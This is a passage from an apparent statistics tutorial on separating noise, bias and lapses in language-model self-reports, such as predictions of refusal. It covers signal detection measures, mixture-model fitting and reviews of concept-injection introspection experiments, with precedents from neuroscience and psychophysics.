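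Splitting the data by length would expose the problem in the near and middle bins, where the curves for long and short requests would each be flat. The far bins contain no long requests, so the two lengths can't be compared there. A logistic regression that includes length would fill this gap only by extrapolating. It is better to plan from the start to collect both long and short requests at every distance.

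A request may be hard to report on because it is close to the boundary. If so, holding difficulty constant would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### What happens when the scale changes

The researcher could have kept plain refusal rates instead of converting them to log-odds. Nobody knows which scale, if either, matches how a model represents its own tendency to refuse.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. If the error rate is the same at every distance, stretching or compressing the distances doesn't change that. If it falls with distance, it still falls after any rescaling that keeps the cases in order. Both statements assume the cases stay in the same groups. Equal-width bins redrawn on the new scale would contain different cases and could give different counts.

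The width and shape of the cluster, and the estimated noise, depend on the scale used to measure distance from the boundary. On the log-odds scale, the error rate falls eight times as steeply between the near and middle bins as between the middle and far bins. On the refusal-rate scale, where the same bins lie about 0.12, 0.32 and 0.47 from the boundary, it falls only three times as steeply. After allowing for 2% lapses, σ = 1 fits both the near and middle bins on the log-odds scale. On the refusal-rate scale, the near bins imply σ = 0.25 and the middle bins 0.21, as if the reporter's noise shrank away from the boundary. So a statement like "errors extend about one unit from the boundary" can't be interpreted without knowing the scale, and whether the errors follow a bell curve depends partly on the scale.

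Rescaling distance can make a symmetric curve look lopsided. Suppose the researcher measured distance as the odds of refusal minus one. This keeps every request in order and leaves the boundary at zero, but it puts a refusal rate of 82% at +3.5 and one of 18% at −0.78. The error rate is 8% at both, so the cluster appears to spread more than four times as far on the yes side. Comparing the two sides at equal distances makes sense only on a scale that places mirror-image rates, such as 82% and 18%, equally far from the boundary.

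The trend test is affected as well, since it uses the distances as scores. *Armitage's trend test for genome-wide association analysis* explains that the choice of scores doesn't affect the test's validity but does affect its power, or chance of detecting a real trend. In the example, scoring the bins 1, 2 and 3 gives −6.1 standard deviations on each side instead of −5.6, and squaring the distances gives −4.9. The difference hardly matters with this much data. With an eighth as many reports and the same error rates, scoring the bins 1, 2 and 3 would give −2.2 and squaring the distances would give −1.7, so only the first would pass the usual cut-off of ±1.96. The researcher should therefore choose the scores in advance too.

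### A precedent from neuroscience

For more than a decade, neuroscientists have predicted behaviour from the distance between a pattern of brain activity and a boundary. Ritchie and Carlson (2016) explain the reasoning behind this distance-to-bound approach in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics*. A scan gives a pattern of activity for each picture a person sees. A simple classifier learns to separate the patterns for animate things, such as animals, from those for inanimate ones, and the dividing line it finds is the boundary. If the brain relies on the same information, patterns close to the line should give ambiguous evidence, and people should be slower to categorize those pictures.

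Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues (2014), in *Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance*, tested this with existing brain scans for 92 objects and reaction times from a different group of people. That group still answered faster for objects further from the boundary.

Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, recorded the magnetic fields of 29 people's brains while they looked at 24 pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether the object was animate. In the other, they ignored the object and judged whether a letter on top of it was a vowel. Distances measured during the letter task still predicted how quickly people categorized the objects, but not how quickly they judged the letters, so the pictures with larger distances didn't simply speed up every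 response.

*Asymmetric Compression of Representational Space for Object Animacy Categorization* (Grootswagers, Ritchie and colleagues, 2017) examined both reaction time and error, which are different measures, using 48 objects in sharp and blurred versions and 20 participants. People were more accurate on objects further from the boundary. Blurring lowered accuracy for both animate and inanimate objects, but it reduced the measured distance from the boundary only for animate ones.

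Animals and objects tend to differ in shape, which might explain the results of these studies. For *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) chose pictures of eight pets, eight insects, eight tools and eight vegetables, so that the animate and inanimate categories had equal numbers of long, "bar-like" things and compact, "blob-like" ones. A classifier that used only simple image properties could tell the two shapes apart 88% of the time but could not tell animate from inanimate. Fifteen people categorized the pictures in a scanner, and the researchers adjusted their reaction times for errors. In a brain region that responds to objects, the correlation between distance and adjusted reaction time was −0.58 for animate things, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Shape is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. For inanimate things the correlation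 was only −0.12, and unreliable measurements could not explain why it was so weak.

All four studies show the same imbalance between the categories, which the researchers found by analysing the two sides separately. Their method is still cruder than a signed error-rate curve. Ritchie and colleagues, for example, used absolute distances, so an animate object whose brain pattern fell far over on the inanimate side of the line counted as a far case.

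Behaviour doesn't always depend on a distance that researchers can measure. A more recent study, *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (Singer, Karapetian and colleagues, 2025), used 60 pictures of natural and man-made scenes. A classifier could use activity in any of the three main brain regions examined to tell the two kinds apart, but greater distance from the classifier's boundary predicted faster answers in only two. In parts of the right occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, greater distance went with slower answers. Similarly, a language model's reports might not depend on a boundary that a researcher finds in its internal activity. The error-rate curve may then be flat, and errors that look like uniform noise may cluster around a boundary that nobody has measured.

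## How can bias be told from noise?

To check whether errors favour one answer, the researcher compares error rates at equal distances on either side of the boundary. Apart from chance, only bias makes these rates differ. A trend test can't show this bias.

In the invented data set of 600 requests, the two sides had the same counts. Suppose two more models are given the same test, both with σ = 1. One has a threshold shift of b = 0.5, so it tends to predict refusal only when its reading is somewhat above the boundary. The other has its threshold in the right place but a blanket bias of λ = 0.2, so it outputs "no" in a fifth of its reports regardless of the request. The table gives the expected number of errors in each bin of 100 requests.

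| Distance | Threshold shift, true label yes | Threshold shift, true label no | Blanket bias, true label yes | Blanket bias, true label no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 16 | 45 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

At distance 0.5, the model with the blanket bias makes 20 more errors on yes cases than on no cases, a gap of 3.0 standard deviations. At distance 3.5 the gap is again 20 errors, but there it amounts to 4.7 standard deviations, because reporting noise adds almost no errors so far out. (When one of the counts is zero, Fisher's exact test is safer than this normal approximation.)

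The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the bins. It takes the number of wrong reports on the yes side of each bin, subtracts the number expected if both sides had the same error rate, and adds up the differences. The sum is 17 + 7 + 0 = 24 for the threshold shift and 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 for the blanket bias. Both are a little over six standard deviations from zero, so the test easily detects either bias but doesn't tell them apart.

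The far bins distinguish a shift from a blanket bias, because only the blanket bias still causes errors there. This works only if the bins are far out compared with the shift. A model with a shift of b = 3.5 would still get half of the requests at +3.5 wrong.

### Testing at the boundary

If a scale has no cases far from the boundary, the researcher can look at the boundary itself, where an unbiased reporter should say yes half the time. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of this kind for data that people have labelled to train a classifier. The test checks whether labelling mistakes are equally common in both classes, because under mild conditions only unequal rates distort what the classifier learns.

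Let η be the probability that the correct label is yes. Annotators flip a share α of the correct yes labels to no, and a share β of the correct no labels to yes. A recorded yes is either a correct yes that survived or a no that someone flipped, so its probability is

η(1 − α) + (1 − η)β = (1 − α − β)η + β

For a case with η = 1/2, the probability of a recorded yes label is (1 − α + β)/2. If the flip rates α and β are equal, this is 1/2, however high they are. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, it is 0.85/2, or 42.5%. For example, if 200 such cases have 100 correct yes labels and 100 correct no labels, annotators flip 20 of the yes labels and 5 of the no labels, which leaves 80 + 5 = 85 recorded yes labels, or 42.5% of 200.

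This is the same reporting model, with α in place of λ, β for γ, and η for the S-shaped curve. In a test of refusal predictions, the cases with η = 1/2 would be requests the model refuses about half the time, if its threshold is in the right place.

Poyiadzi and colleagues fit a logistic curve to all the recorded labels and read off its value at the cases known to have η = 1/2, which they call anchor points. If that value is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half, they reject the hypothesis that the flip rates are equal. The anchor points need not have η of exactly one half, as long as they scatter evenly around it. Randomly chosen cases would not work, because they centre on the overall share of yes labels instead. A researcher with plenty of boundary requests could skip the curve and count answers. If 170 of 400 answers are yes, the share is 42.5%, which is 3 standard deviations below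 one half. With only 100 answers, the same share would be 1.5 standard deviations below.

A threshold shift also moves this figure. A reporter with no lapses and b = 0.19σ says yes at the boundary with probability Φ(−0.19), which is again 42.5%. The test therefore shows the direction of a bias but not its form. Even if the researcher knows that lapses are the cause, the test gives only the difference between the two flip rates, so rates of 15% and zero would also produce 42.5%. To estimate each rate separately, the researcher needs far cases, some with η close to 1 and some with η close to 0.

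The logistic curve is a strong assumption. If lapses make the reports level off at 10% and 90%, and most of the cases lie on one side, the fitted curve can miss 50% at the boundary even though the flip rates are equal. Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood*, replace the single curve with local ones that give more weight to nearby cases. They recommend this version unless the researcher knows the logistic form is right. However, the local version needs more data, the researcher must decide how wide "nearby" should be, and the smoothing introduces some bias of its own.

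Another test is whether the errors depend on the individual case. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, applied it to Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs in 14 categories, many of them mislabelled. If the mistakes depended only on the true category, nobody could predict which photographs had wrong labels, and any classifier would disagree with at least 38% of the labels it had not seen. A network trained on half of the photographs disagreed with only 16% of the labels on the rest, so it must have learned to predict some of the mistakes.

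A researcher could try the same with self-reports by training a classifier to predict them from the requests. With flip rates of 20% and 5% and equal numbers of yes and no cases, the classifier would get at least 12.5% of its predictions wrong if the flips depended only on the true label. If it did better, uniform noise and blanket bias could not fully explain the flips. The flips might still be unrelated to distance, because the classifier could be using topic or length.

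### Sensitivity and criterion

The measure d′, or sensitivity, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. The theory pairs it with the criterion, c, which measures how readily the observer says yes. Both depend on the hit rate H, the share of yes cases that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of no cases that get a yes:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

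Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the reporter is biased toward saying no, and a negative c means it is biased toward saying yes. A model that always says yes has a perfect hit rate, but its d′ is zero because its false-alarm rate is just as high (Ferrara, 2026, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*).

A single value of c can't distinguish a threshold shift from a blanket bias. Pooled over all distances, the threshold-shift model in the table has c = 0.39 (H = 78%, F = 6%), and the blanket-bias model has c = 0.38 (H = 70%, F = 10%). Their d′ values differ (2.3 and 1.8), but extra reporting noise could also explain a lower d′.

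Calculating c separately at each distance works better. For a threshold shift, H at distance d is Φ((d − b)/σ) and F is Φ((−d − b)/σ). In the formula for c, d cancels and leaves b/σ, which is 0.5 at every distance in this example. For the blanket bias, c rises from about 0.3 at distance 0.5 to 0.5 at 1.5 and 1.4 at 3.5. In practice, c is hard to estimate at large distances because Φ⁻¹ is infinite when a bin contains no errors.

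### The yes/no injection experiment

Bias is harder to catch when the experiment itself causes it. In injection experiments, researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity, usually one that represents a concept such as "dust", and ask whether the model notices it. One way to make the pattern is to record the activity that the word produces and subtract the average activity for other words.

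Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", and asked it whether it had detected one, YES or NO. They tried ten concepts at eight of the model's layers (stages of processing) and five strengths, with ten sentences for each combination.

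The researchers used the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next word. The YES score minus the NO score is the log-odds of YES over NO. Without an injection this difference was −3.96, or odds of about 52 to 1 in favour of NO. The researchers subtracted this baseline, so that any movement towards YES counted as a detection. Accuracy then reached 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer, where guessing would give 50%. The weakest injections at that layer gave 59.5%, and from layer 12 onwards accuracy stayed within a few points of 50% at every strength.

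The researchers then made the same injections while asking questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For the strongest injections at the first layer, the difference moved towards YES by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The injections made YES more likely whatever the question was, so the 97.3% was not evidence of detection. Even after the difference rose by 3.19 from −3.96, NO was still about twice as likely as YES.

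The usual check for false alarms can miss this bias, because it appears only on trials with an injection, where the correct answer is always yes. A model that detects nothing could therefore answer yes often on those trials and never on the others, which would give it a high d′.

### Do larger models pass?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar control for Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger model. Injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. In a follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) accept this result and suggest that the problem may not arise in models with sufficient capacity.

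Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that the Claude control counted answers instead of measuring logits. If an injection raises the logit of a yes from −8 to −4 on a factual question, the probability of a yes rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, and hardly any answers change. A shift of the same size from −2 to +2 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. A firm "no" to a factual question can therefore hide a bias large enough to flip the answer to the detection question.

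Sridharan measured logits in 14 open-weight models. On average, injections moved the logits no further towards yes on the detection question than on factual questions (a difference of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16). The difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found that injections moved Mistral 22B towards "yes" on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" in much the same way as on the detection question. He suggested that a disturbance confuses the model and moves a firm "no" towards even odds between the two answers. The bias may therefore reflect this confusion rather than a preference for "yes".

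Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reduced this confusion by removing the injection before asking the question, so the model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, had to rely on what remained of the earlier processing. When the prompt included a document explaining how introspection might work, an injection raised the probability of a yes from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

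Injections changed the probabilities on factual control questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but Sridharan's objection applies to these questions because their probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, make a fairer comparison. Their probabilities changed by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they changed more than those on the detection question. A task in which the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine gives better evidence for detection, because a general lean towards yes can't explain the results. With the best prompt, the model picked several of the concepts far more often than chance, though it never picked "cats" or "bread".

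*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 11% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Injections also had little effect on the answers to most plain factual questions.

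The results changed when the control questions used the same framing as the detection question ("on 50% of trials, I will..."). At one injection setting, Qwen said it could feel its hands 29% of the time and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, which suggests some detection in addition to a bias specific to the framing. But at many other layers, the injected model was just as likely to say a different model had received the injection. The researchers had earlier treated the gap between the model's reports about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this when a longer prompt about the model itself reduced its reports by a similar amount.

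In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple "yes" direction inside Gemma 3 27B could explain its reports. They injected the difference between two concepts' patterns, and then its exact opposite. If detection depended only on a push along one direction, the model could detect at most one of the two. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, it detected both injections 23% of the time. This counts against a simple push towards yes, but less against Godet's explanation, because a disturbance in either direction could weaken a firm "no".

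Ferrara found that none of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters detected when a run had been altered. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the altered run got the higher detection score 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. The test could reveal the ability, because a model trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. One untrained model gave the same yes/no answer every time but was less confident after an alteration. That could be weak detection, or the same drift towards uncertainty.

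A yes to "did you detect an injected thought?" is poor evidence of detection in small models. Larger open models probably do detect some injected thoughts, but how much is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on the prompt and on which controls the researcher subtracts. No published control on the large Claude models reports logits, so Sridharan's objection to the results from those models remains open.

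### Control questions and reversed wording

A good control question has the same framing as the self-report question, and the model's baseline answer to it is an equally firm "no". For Llama 3.1 8B, that would mean a question with baseline log-odds near −4. The researcher should compare the shifts in log-odds and report them alongside the answers.

Reversing the question helps identify the kind of bias. The table shows how an injection should shift each answer, assuming that without one the model answers no to the first two questions and yes to the others.

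| Explanation | "Did you detect an injected thought?" | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Was this a control trial?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Towards yes | No change | Towards no | No change |
| Lean towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes |
| Drift towards uncertainty | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards no | Towards no |

The factual questions need reversing too, because reversing only the detection question would not separate detection from drift. Sridharan asked all four kinds of question and got mixed results. Qwen-235B moved towards no on both reversed questions, as drift predicts, and Gemma-1B moved towards yes on both. Qwen-14B became more likely to call an injected trial a control trial, which none of the three explanations predicts if its other answers drift towards uncertainty. Sridharan found a clearer pattern after sorting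 the questions by their starting point instead of by model, with strong preferences for either answer tending to shrink.

The question can also name a concept. A comment on Morris and Plunkett's *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025) suggests asking about a concept other than the injected one, which should make a model that is only guessing lean towards no. Sridharan tried a version of this, for example injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept and then asking about "oceans". None of the 14 models said yes significantly more readily when the concepts matched. This is evidence against the models recognizing the concept, but they could still have noticed something unusual.

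Reversing the wording of the question is simpler for ordinary self-reports, where nothing disturbs the model. Suppose a model answers yes to "Will you refuse this?" for 70% of boundary requests and to "Will you comply with this?" for 46%. The average is 58%, so the model leans towards the word "yes" by 8 percentage points. Its lean towards predicting refusal is half the difference, or 12 points. This assumes that the two leans add up and that the model understands both wordings equally well. Asking only the first question would have shown a single bias of 20 points. Averaging the predictions from both wordings would remove the lean towards "yes" but not the one towards refusal.

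The researcher can also avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of ten sentences had received an injection, and it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also often tell which of two injections was stronger. A bias towards yes can't raise the score on either task, and moving the injection through all ten positions cancels any preference for a particular number. For refusals, the researcher could show the model two requests and ask which one it is more likely to refuse. This compares the two readings without using a threshold, so it can show how well the model tells requests apart but can't measure b.

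## How do mixture models divide the errors, and when do they fail?

The trend test checks for clustering and the comparison of sides checks for bias, but a real reporter probably has some of each, plus lapses. A mixture model estimates all three at once. It assumes that each report comes either from a noisy reading of the state or from a lapse. We can't observe which source produced a particular report, but the two produce different patterns of error, because only errors from noise disappear with distance.

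The reporting model is already a mixture of this kind. A share 1 − γ − λ of reports depends on the reading, and the rest are lapses. To fit the model, the researcher looks for the values of σ, b, λ and γ that make the observed reports most probable. If P(x) is the probability of a yes at signed distance x, each yes contributes a factor P(x) to the likelihood and each no contributes 1 − P(x). For independent reports, the likelihood is the product:

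L(σ, b, λ, γ) = ∏ P(xᵢ)^yᵢ × [1 − P(xᵢ)]^(1 − yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if report i is yes and 0 if it is no. A product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, so software uses its logarithm, the log-likelihood.

For the invented data set of 600 requests with symmetric errors, the best fit has σ = 0.99, b = 0 and λ = γ = 2%, so about 24 of the 600 reports are lapses. Half of those are right by luck, so lapses account for about 12 of the 84 errors and noise for the other 72. Under this fit, an error at distance 3.5 has a 99% chance of being a lapse, while one at distance 0.5 has a 6% chance.

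### Choosing between versions

Fixing some of the model's parameters gives simpler versions, which statisticians call nested because each is a special case of the full model. Freeing a parameter never makes the fit worse, so we have to test whether it improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

The likelihood-ratio test compares two nested versions of a model. Its statistic, W, is twice the difference between their maximum log-likelihoods. If the larger version has one extra parameter and that parameter is unnecessary, W normally exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

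AIC and BIC (the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria) can rank any number of versions, and lower scores are better. Each score is −2 times the maximum log-likelihood plus a penalty for each free parameter. The penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of reports for BIC. With 600 reports, the BIC penalty is 6.4, so BIC favours simpler versions more than AIC does.

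The table gives AIC scores for the symmetric data set and the two biased models from the comparison of sides, one with a threshold shift of 0.5 and one with a blanket bias of 20%.

| Version | Free parameters | Symmetric errors | Threshold shift | Blanket bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, equal lapse rates | σ, λ = γ | 406 | 379 | 562 |
| No lapses | σ, b | 418 | 338 | 538 |
| No shift | σ, λ, γ | 408 | 376 | 508 |
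| Equal lapse rates | σ, b, λ = γ | 408 | 340 | 540 |
| All free | σ, b, λ, γ | 410 | 342 | 510 |

In each column, the simplest version that includes the true process has the lowest score, and BIC selects the same version in all three. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test detected both biases but couldn't distinguish them, whereas here the scores for the right and wrong explanations differ by at least 30 points.

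### Testing for a lapse rate of zero

In the symmetric data set, a model with no lapses and no shift has a maximum log-likelihood of −206.8. Allowing equal lapse rates raises it to −200.8, so W is about 12.1. The usual critical value of 3.84 is wrong for this test because a lapse rate of zero is at the edge of the possible range.

The critical value 3.84 applies when an estimate can miss the truth in either direction, but a lapse rate can't be negative. Suppose a reporter never lapses. In about half of all data sets, the far cases will contain fewer errors than the curve predicts, so the estimated lapse rate will stay at zero and W will be zero. Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests*, showed that in large samples W is zero half the time and follows its usual distribution the other half. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore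 requires the value that the usual distribution exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71. A researcher who used 3.84 would have a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and would miss some real lapses.

The observed 12.1 is far above either value. By Self and Liang's rule, a value at least that large would come up about once in 4,000 data sets if there were no lapses and the noise followed a bell curve.

Other tests at the edge are more complicated. If the researcher tests λ = 0 and γ = 0 together, W follows a mixture of three distributions whose weights depend on how the two estimates are related. If the estimates are independent, the critical value is 4.23 instead of the usual 5.99. If the researcher tests only γ but the true λ is also zero, part of W's distribution has no standard form.

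A problem also arises at the opposite extreme, where every report is a lapse. The reading then has no effect on the reports, so σ and b can take any value without changing the predictions. A researcher would face this problem when testing whether the reports carry any information about the state. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews many problems of this type, including a mixture of bell curves for which W grows without limit as the sample grows.

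The parametric bootstrap avoids most of this theory. The researcher fits the simpler version, uses it to simulate thousands of data sets with the same distances, and fits both versions to each one. The p-value is the share of simulated W values at least as large as the observed one. Brazzale and Mameli note that this method works in finite samples even for their irregular mixture. It is also safer for the symmetric data set, because the version without lapses predicts fewer than one error in the 200 far reports, and large-sample theory is unreliable with counts that small.

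### How one lapse can flatten a curve

Researchers sometimes skip the test and assume that there are no lapses. Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed how much this can distort the fitted curve, using a hypothetical observer who has to detect a faint visual signal in blocks of 50 trials. In the block with the strongest signal, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one, has to guess, and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve allows no lapses, this one error cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the slope hardly changes (1.062) and the estimated lapse rate is 1.4%.

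A steep curve gives an error on such an easy trial a probability close to zero, so its logarithm is a large negative number. In a model without lapses, only flattening the whole curve can make the error more probable.

The same thing happens in the symmetric data set. When the model leaves out lapses, the best-fitting σ rises from 0.99 to 1.33, mostly because of four errors in the far bins. This makes the reporter look a third noisier than it is and the cluster of errors around the boundary look wider. A researcher who ignores a little uniform noise will therefore mistake it for extra margin-for-error clustering.

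Collecting more data doesn't correct the bias caused by leaving lapses out of the model. Wichmann and Hill simulated observers with lapse rates up to 5% and found that fits without lapses underestimated the slope by up to 30%. As the number of trials grew, the bias stayed about the same size while the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so with 960 trials the 95% interval often excluded the true one.

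Wichmann and Hill recommend letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6%. In their simulations, this made estimates of thresholds and slopes nearly unbiased with 480 trials or more. Prins could not replicate that result in 2012. He found systematic bias in both estimates even with the lapse rate free, especially when an adaptive method chose the trials. Such methods use earlier answers to choose the next stimulus and tend to place trials near the threshold.

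Researchers should be careful about applying this advice to self-reports. A 6% cap on the lapse rate suits attentive adults in a laboratory, but a language model might give a false "no" 20% of the time. Wichmann and Hill also warn that the fitted lapse rate is a poor estimate of the true one, because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials have much effect on the fit. This is a bigger problem for self-reports, where the lapse rates are part of what researchers want to measure.

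### When no case is far from the boundary

*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a demonstration for users of the Palamedes Toolbox, a curve-fitting package, shows that even a large experiment can reveal little about the lapse rate. It simulates an observer who never lapses and who completes 3,000 two-choice trials, 600 at each of five signal strengths. Even at the strongest signal, the observer answers only about 87% of trials correctly. The best-fitting curve has a lapse rate of 6.6%, but curves with rates of 0% and 10% fit about equally well. The 3,000 trials only slightly narrow the range of plausible lapse rates assumed at the start.

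The cause is a trade-off between the slope and the lapse rate. A reporter with less noise and some lapses can have nearly the same error rates as one with more noise and no lapses, as long as all the cases are close to the boundary:

| Distance | Error rate with σ = 1 and no lapses | Error rate with σ = 0.87 and λ = γ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.5% |
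| 1 | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

Telling these two reporters apart would take about 100,000 reports if the cases were only at the first four distances. A hundred reports at distance 4 would usually be enough, because the second reporter would make about five errors and the first none.

So the best fix is to include easy cases. For refusal predictions, these would be requests that the model almost always answers or almost always refuses (a distance of 4 on the log-odds scale means a refusal rate of about 2% or 98%). The researcher needs both kinds to estimate λ and γ separately.

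Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, used easy trials to check whether six- to nine-year-olds were paying attention. The children judged which of two patterns of dots moved faster, and each procedure included 16 trials on which the difference was obvious. As Manning and colleagues point out, a child who responds at random on 10% of trials will get only 5% of the easy ones wrong. Sixteen trials are too few to measure a rate that low, because such a child would have a 44% chance of making no errors on them.

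Another option is to estimate a single lapse rate across several conditions, such as different topics or wordings. Palamedes Toolbox calls this a fair assumption in most cases, since a lapse by definition ignores the stimulus. The assumption failed badly for the rats that Pisupati and colleagues trained. Their total lapse rate was around 20% with clicks or flashes alone, but 6% with both together. With one lapse rate for all three conditions, the rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than is mathematically possible. With a separate lapse rate for each condition, their performance matched the theoretical best.

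A hierarchical model gives each condition or language model its own lapse rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a condition with few easy cases also draws on data from the others. This should do less harm than a single shared rate when the rates differ. But if no condition includes easy cases, the other conditions add little information about the lapse rate.

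### Lapses that are not noise

A lapse component need not be uniform noise, even with plenty of easy cases and a convincing fit. The clearest evidence comes from rodents. Models with lapses fit better than models without them for all 17 of Pisupati's rats by AIC and for 15 by BIC, so the errors on easy trials were real. The researchers then interleaved ordinary trials with ones where the clicks were informative but the flashes always came at 12 per second, close to the category boundary of 12.5. Both kinds of trial had sound and light, so they should have held the rats' attention equally well, but the rats lapsed more when the flashes were uninformative. They made almost no mistakes when a light showed them which port held the water, so clumsiness doesn't explain the lapses either. Pisupati and colleagues conclude that the rats explored more when they were less certain.

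Gupta and colleagues found a different cause of apparent lapses in 152 rats that listened to two streams of clicks and chose the side with more. Most rats leaned towards a side that had just brought a reward. A model in which earlier choices and rewards set the starting point of each decision outperformed one without this history in 147 of the 152 rats. When the starting point is far to one side, even strong evidence for the other side may not change the choice, which then looks like a lapse. History probably doesn't explain all the lapses, because on average only about 17% of them varied with the previous trial.

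Psychologists who study visual memory have had a long dispute over the same issue. In a typical experiment, people look at several coloured items and later pick the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. Zhang and Luck proposed in 2008 that each answer is either a noisy memory or a pure guess. In the notation of *mixtur*, a software package for such experiments, the probability of an answer θ̂ when the true colour is θ is

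p(θ̂) = (1 − pᵤ)φ(θ̂ − θ) + pᵤ/2π

where φ is a bell curve wrapped around the wheel and pᵤ is the share of guesses. The fitted pᵤ rises with the number of items, which Zhang and Luck took as evidence that memory holds a fixed number of items and nothing at all about the rest.

Other models reproduce the rise in fitted guesses without any guessing. *No Evidence for an Item Limit in Change Detection* describes a model by van den Berg and colleagues in which people remember every item, but with varying precision. Fitting Zhang and Luck's mixture to this model's output gave more "guesses" for larger sets. Schurgin, Wixted and Brady, in *Psychophysical scaling reveals a unified theory of visual memory strength*, measure how similar different colours look, then explain the whole distribution of errors with a single number for memory strength. *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* shows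 that a weaker neural signal is enough to change the fitted share of guesses, though it accepts that people sometimes guess, for example because they blinked.

If people knew nothing about some items, their answers about those items should be spread evenly around the wheel. An earlier study had found nearly flat distributions for the items that people reported last. In all four experiments of *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*, the answers peaked around the true colour. That counts against the idea that people usually remember nothing about those items, but a mixture of some knowledge and some guessing would also produce a peak. Comparing how well the models fit doesn't settle the matter, because the single-strength model has fit better than the mixture even in simulations of a memory with a fixed limit.

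The same confusion could easily arise with self-reports. A model might never lapse but judge some requests much less precisely than others, with σ = 0.9 for 88% of them and σ = 3.5 for the other 12%. Its error rates at distances 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 would be 31%, 8% and 2%, almost exactly the rates in the symmetric data set. The mixture fit would attribute nearly all the far errors to lapses, although they come from imprecise readings of the difficult 12%.

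The test for lapses therefore depends on the assumed shape of the noise. W is 12.1 with a bell curve and 4.7 with a logistic curve, which has somewhat fatter tails. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, W is only about 1, well short of 2.71.

### A checklist for fitting

1. Simulate before collecting data. The researcher picks realistic values of σ, b, λ and γ, generates reports at the planned distances, fits the model and checks whether the estimates come back close to the true values. This should cover a range of lapse rates, including zero. Gupta and colleagues ran such a check on their own lapse estimates. If the lapse rates don't come back, the plan needs more easy cases. It also helps to start each fit from several different values, because the software can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one.

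2. Compare observed and predicted errors in each signed bin. Without lapses, the best fit to the symmetric data set predicts 35, 13 and 0.4 errors per bin, against 32, 8 and 2 in the data. It predicts too many errors near the boundary and too few far away, which is typical of missing lapses or fat tails. An overall measure of fit can miss a pattern like this. In one of Wichmann and Hill's examples, the total misfit was unremarkable, but the residuals (the gaps between data and curve) had a correlation of −0.61 with the predictions, far stronger than chance would explain.

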